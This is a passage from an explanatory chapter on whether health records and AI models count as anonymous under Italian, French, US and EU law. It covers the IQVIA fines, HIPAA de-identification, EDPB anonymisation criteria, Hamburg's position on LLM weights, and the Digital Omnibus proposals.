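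Rijo (2026) reports in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* that IQVIA commissioned an add-on for the doctors' practice-management software. The add-on extracted patient records and sent them to the company, and in return IQVIA paid for each doctor's software subscription. The prescriptions table alone listed every medicine prescribed to every enrolled patient. IQVIA used the database for statistical studies, not to train a chatbot, but a developer could easily have bought similar records as training data.

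Each patient had a code instead of a name, and the code stayed the same for years, so anyone with the database could connect all of one patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and vaccinations, along with their year of birth, sex and location. IQVIA argued that the code was a meaningless string of characters. The Garante replied that making an identifier unreadable does not make the record behind it any less unique (Hennis, 2026, *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*).

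Suppose an area has 400 women born in the same year, and someone knows five facts about one of them, such as a fracture in 2019 and a course of antidepressants in 2021. If a quarter of the women share each fact and the facts are unrelated, the expected number who match all five by chance is 400 × (1/4)⁵, or about 0.4, so the five facts will often be enough to single her out. If the code changed every year, an attacker would find it much harder to connect the fracture with the antidepressants.

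IQVIA also relied on an assessment that gave the database a final risk value of 3, which it called low. The assessment used k-anonymity, which requires at least k people to share each combination of chosen details. The Garante objected that this method considers only some of the details in a record. In one example, 400 women share a birth year, sex and location, so those details don't single anyone out, but adding medical history could. According to Hennis, a company in IQVIA's group carried out the assessment.

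Using tests also found in European guidelines, the Garante asked whether someone could single out a person, link their records to other data, or infer something new about them. It held that the ability to re-identify patients was enough, whether or not IQVIA meant to use it. The finding is therefore not evidence that anyone had used the records to track down a patient.

The European Data Protection Board reports that the database also contained direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients, and health data for about 3,080 of them. Doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses into free-text fields, and the add-on did not remove them. The same kind of failure left a name in the last line of Ilona Varga's note. Hennis writes that IQVIA had not verified the extracted data.

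Those patients make up only about one in 300 of the total, so by that measure the removal of direct identifiers had worked for more than 99% of patients. A filter with that success rate would score very well in a benchmark. But the Garante's main objection applied to everyone in the database. Even if IQVIA had deleted every name in the free text, the fixed codes and detailed histories would still have made the records personal data.

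IQVIA described itself as a technological and financial partner in a project led by the doctors' professional society. The Garante held it responsible from the moment the records left each doctor's computer, because IQVIA had chosen the add-on, paid for it and used the results for its own business. To continue, IQVIA has 120 days to establish a legal basis, inform patients and assess the risks. Alternatively, the doctors can anonymise the records themselves, under safeguards set by the Garante. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal.

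France's regulator, CNIL, had fined another IQVIA subsidiary €5 million four months earlier. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) reports that the company ran two large health databases, one of them supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies. CNIL had authorised both, but found that IQVIA had not followed safeguards meant to limit the risks to patients. CNIL also rejected the claim that the data was anonymous, according to GRC Report's *France’s Privacy Regulator Calls IQVIA’s Bluff With €5 Million Health Data Fine*. Two fines against one corporate group do not show how common these faults are in other health databases, most of which no regulator has inspected so closely.

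## What legal standards require of inputs and outputs

Italy's regulator judged IQVIA's database by what someone could still learn from it, even though the company had replaced patients' names with codes. American health law lets a hospital choose between a similar test, called expert determination, and the simpler Safe Harbor list of identifiers to remove.

### Safe Harbor and expert determination

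A list of identifiers is easy to follow but leaves little room for error. HHS treats a doctor's free text like a database field, so the hospital has to remove a recognisable listed identifier wherever it appears. A filter that finds 98% of names does not meet that standard, and leaving "Varga Ilona" in the last line of the hospital's note would breach it.

The actual-knowledge condition covers some details that the list misses. Besides the former university president, HHS gives three examples. A hospital may know that the researcher receiving the data is related to a patient and would recognise the patient's unusual series of operations. It may know that the press reported a multiple birth that also appears in the data. Or somebody may have told it that the recipient has a table for identifying patients. In each case the hospital already knows about the specific problem, but a hospital that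 has never thought about directories of instrument makers can still comply.

Expert determination requires an expert to judge the risk that the data could identify someone and to document the analysis. The risk must be "very small", but HHS doesn't define that with a number, and it doesn't require the expert to have a particular qualification. It suggests considering whether a detail stays the same over time, whether it appears in a source that also gives names, and how few people share it. HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code together single out about 0.04% of Americans. The risk can also depend on the price of sources that give names. North Carolina gave out its voter list free, while Wisconsin charged over $15,000, so the same data could be riskier in North Carolina.

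An expert would probably remove or blur Varga's trade, which is rare, seldom changes and appears beside her name on a workshop website. Her levodopa dose could stay, because doses change and no public source lists them.

The result depends on the expert's assumptions about recipients, and those assumptions can go out of date. HHS drew on a 2010 workshop for its guidance. Matching records then took far more skilled work than it does with today's AI agents. Some experts put a time limit on their certificates, but HIPAA does not require one.

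Neither method requires anyone to check whether an assistant trained on the hospital's scrubbed notes can identify a patient from them. HIPAA would protect the information again if the hospital itself deliberately identified a patient from the notes.

### The European test of anonymity

Data falls outside the GDPR only if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person, and European law has no equivalent of the Safe Harbor list. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explains how to apply this test. It is a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, with or without a name. For data to fall outside the GDPR, the chance of this must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, once an assessor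 has considered every means that people are reasonably likely to use.

Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. Suppose a hospital sends extracts from its records to an independent research institute that has no way to identify the patients. The extracts are personal data for the hospital but may be anonymous for the institute. They are not anonymous if the institute is likely to pass them to someone who can identify the patients. They are also personal data for a contractor that works on the hospital's instructions, because the hospital's ability to identify patients counts as the contractor's own.

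The EDPB warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive and gives a contractual promise less weight than a legal prohibition. It also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification. This approach resembles expert determination more than Safe Harbor.

A dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If a company handles all the records together, the GDPR applies to the whole set when only a few people are identifiable. IQVIA's database still identified a few patients directly, which would have been enough for the GDPR to apply even without the fixed codes.

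The EDPB proposes three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record with information about the same person from another source.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful.

A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the data being tested, and could not come from general knowledge or facts about the wider population. For example, a bank's old loan records may show that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. If the bank applies this pattern to a new customer, it produces personal data about that customer, but the old records can still be anonymous.

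One way to check whether an inference about a person comes from their record is to remove the record and anonymise the data again using the same method. If someone can infer Ilona Varga's illness equally well from the anonymised data with and without her record, the inference does not come from her record. Differential privacy uses the same comparison but sets a numerical limit on the difference, which the EDPB does not.

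Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails any of them, the holder must investigate further, because a unique record identifies a person only if someone has a way to connect it to them.

### One scrubbed note under the three criteria

Here is Varga's note after the hospital has removed her name, her diagnosis and the identifiers on the Safe Harbor list:

> The patient was born in 1961 and was seen in Vermont in 2024. They make harpsichords but can no longer string an instrument alone. Their levodopa was raised to three times daily, and they are to ring Dr Hale about nausea.

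| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Is another patient in the collection a harpsichord maker born in 1961? | Fails if there is none |
| No Linkage | Does another source describe the same woman? | Fails if a directory lists her trade and state |
| No Inference | Can a reader learn something about her that depends on this note? | Fails, because levodopa points to Parkinson's disease |

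The fact that levodopa treats Parkinson's disease is in any textbook, but only the note reveals that this woman takes it. If the hospital deleted the note, the inference about her would disappear. By contrast, a model that learned from thousands of notes that levodopa can cause nausea, and then warned a new patient about it, would not breach the criterion, because it would have learned the same thing without Varga's note.

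The hospital would then have to ask who could make the connection. Because the directory is public, anyone who obtains the note could, so the note is personal data. The same text may still qualify as de-identified under Safe Harbor.

Generalising the note to "craftworker, in her sixties, New England" would probably solve the first two problems if other patients fit the description. The third could remain, because if every such craftworker in the collection takes levodopa, someone who knows that Varga is among them learns what illness she has without knowing which note is hers.

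### When a trained model counts as anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December, the EDPB (2024) concluded that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even though the weights contain no separate record for each patient. Regulators must therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. To be anonymous, a model must pose only an insignificant likelihood, for any person whose data the developer used in training, that someone could extract that data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

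An exclusion rule is relevant evidence that a model is anonymous, but it cannot settle the question. Regulators should also consider which sources the developer left out, how it filtered the rest, its training method, its output controls and the results of simulated attacks. The EDPB notes that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Output controls may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the weights. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than a public one. If a regulator cannot confirm from a developer's documents that its measures work, it can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. The uncorroborated scores that OpenAI gave Canada's regulators would be weak support for a claim of anonymity.

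The standard is very demanding for a model trained on the web, because a developer would need evidence about the people most exposed in the training data. Neither an average leakage rate nor differential privacy offers much assurance about a phone number that appears on hundreds of pages.

The opinion is less clear about correct guesses. Suppose a chatbot works out Tamsin Orrowby's Gmail address from her name, and the address was also in the training data. One passage requires that outputs do not relate to people in the training data, which could cover the guess, but the EDPB's summary of the test refers only to obtaining the data used in training. The comparison in the 2026 draft suggests that the guess does not show that the model holds her data if a model trained without her page would produce the address just as readily. Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning when they tested people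 outside the training set.

Even then, the chatbot's answer is personal data because it gives a real woman's email address. A company with an anonymous model could therefore still have to justify what its product tells people.

### The Hamburg authority's view

In a discussion paper of July 2024, five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model does not store personal data. Training splits text into tokens, and the model keeps only mathematical relationships between them. On this view, the weights contain no record of Ilona Varga, so storing the model does not count as processing her data, and she cannot demand that anyone correct or delete her data in it. The GDPR would still apply to training, users' prompts and the model's answers. Hamburg also held that unlawful training does not by itself make it unlawful to use the finished model.

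This has practical advantages. A hospital could install another company's model without being responsible for everything that company had scraped from the web. Someone harmed by an answer would still have rights against whoever ran the chatbot, so the law would focus on the stage where most people encounter the harm.

Under the EDPB's opinion, information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form that only software can read. The test is whether someone can recover it by reasonable means. Extraction studies suggest that this is possible. Nasr and colleagues' attack on ChatGPT cost only about $200, which is hardly a disproportionate effort.

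Hamburg's description fits many people better than that reply suggests, since most of the correct email addresses in Luo and colleagues' tests appear to have been guesses. Hamburg may therefore be right about most people whose details appear once in a huge crawl, but wrong about people whose details appear often. The EDPB's test protects these people because it applies to any person, so a general statement that models do not store personal data cannot satisfy it.

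The dispute matters most for open models. If the weights are never personal data, a developer can publish a model from which people can extract phone numbers, and the GDPR will apply only to the people who extract them. It would be much easier for a regulator to deal with one developer than with thousands of users.

### Details that reveal a sensitive attribute indirectly

In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR includes data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact. Lithuanian law required an ethics commission to publish declarations of interests by people who worked in public bodies, including the name of a spouse or partner. The declarations did not ask about sexual orientation, but readers could often work it out from that name, so the Court ruled that publishing it fell within Article 9.

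A company that deletes the "sexual orientation" field but keeps the partner's name is therefore still processing sensitive data. If a European hospital deleted "Parkinson's disease" from a patient's note but kept the mention of levodopa, the note would still contain health data. A rule that only deletes fields may satisfy the company's own policy and still leave the data subject to the ban.

The Court did not say how certain the deduction has to be. A partner's name can be almost conclusive, but many other details are weaker clues. If every correlation counted, an ordinary list of addresses could be sensitive data, and few organisations could process one without an exception. Under a rule limited to near-certain deductions, a model could combine a dozen weak clues without triggering the ban until it produced its conclusion.

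A broad ban also makes it harder to audit a system for discrimination, although the EU's AI Act has rules on using sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems.

A later judgment, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), applies the ban to an entire dataset when an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that point. One sensitive item is enough, unless an exception applies. Read literally, one forum post about a named neighbour's depression could make a whole web crawl unlawful. An exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but the neighbour did not write the post.

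### Web scraping and the search-engine judgment

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, address this difficulty. They apply to private organisations that gather text from the web to train generative models and describe exclusion rules at two points.

Before collecting anything, a developer should consider synthetic data, define precisely what data it needs, and filter out unnecessary categories such as bank transactions or locations. It should also skip sites that by their nature hold risky data, such as social networks used mainly by children, and sites that use technical measures to oppose scraping. During and after collection, it should remove items with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers, and where feasible anonymise real data or replace it with synthetic data.

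The EDPB accepts that some sensitive data is likely to get through these filters, and that a developer may not know this until it has collected the data. To avoid treating every such case as a breach, it draws on *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 judgment about people who wanted Google to remove links to pages containing sensitive information about them. The Court held that Article 9 binds a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The search engine must therefore assess a link when the person concerned asks, but need not check the whole web in advance.

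A developer can rely on this reasoning only if four conditions hold:

1. Its processing has relevant similarities to that of a search engine.
2. It collects sensitive data only incidentally, despite measures to prevent this, and never on purpose.
3. It is difficult or impossible to determine whether and how far the data is sensitive, and so to prevent its collection.
4. The developer does what it can to prevent the sensitive data from spreading.

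The fourth condition covers outputs as well as inputs. The developer must filter data before collection, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any, test the model against privacy attacks, filter the model's answers and monitor them continuously. If sensitive data still appears, the developer must act immediately, for example by strengthening the output filter. The EDPB therefore does not accept a good training filter as sufficient, since a developer cannot control everything the model learns.

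AI developers have a weaker case than search engines for having their duties limited in advance. The Court could limit a search engine's duties this way because the search engine could effectively remedy problems afterwards by removing one link for one person. A developer cannot do the equivalent with a trained model, and the EDPB acknowledges that deleting personal data from one is not easy. A standard based on capabilities also creates a perverse incentive, since a company could reduce its obligations by building a system it cannot correct. The EDPB's list of minimum measures reduces this incentive but does not remove it.

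Delisting leaves the original page online but removes it from search results for the person's name. Similarly, an output filter, when it works, leaves the information in the model but keeps it out of the chatbot's answers. The comparison is reasonable for a model that stays on the company's servers, but it fails for an open model, which anyone can run without the filter. The EDPB suggests that unlearning could eventually replace filters if it can guarantee deletion, which current methods can't.

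The third condition may also become harder to meet. A language model can already judge whether a passage discusses someone's health, as the French compar:IA project does with chatbot conversations. As this kind of screening becomes cheaper, developers will find it harder to argue that they could not have known what they were collecting.

### The drafts and the Digital Omnibus

Opinion 28/2024 is final, but both sets of guidelines adopted on 7 July 2026 are consultation versions. The EDPB took comments on the anonymisation draft until 30 October 2026 and may change it before adopting a final text. Even final guidelines would not bind the courts, although regulators would generally follow them.

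The legislation may also change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. One amendment would have added to the GDPR the principle that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported that change and argued in June that member governments were weakening the reform.

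The Commission also proposed a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in AI training sets despite efforts to avoid it. The developer would have to remove any such data it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the exception would explicitly require the developer to keep the data out of the system's outputs instead. The exception would give developers a firmer legal basis than an analogy with search engines.

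White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position member governments agreed in October 2026 keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of identifiers with codes. Under that definition, whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it, as the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB*.

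The governments' plans for AI are more contentious. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says they would open personal data to AI training at the expense of privacy, and the campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the result "massive loopholes for AI". The Council of the EU, which represents those governments, still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. Until they agree, the current GDPR applies, and a developer with sensitive data in its web crawl can rely only on the existing exceptions and the EDPB's draft reading of a judgment about search engines.
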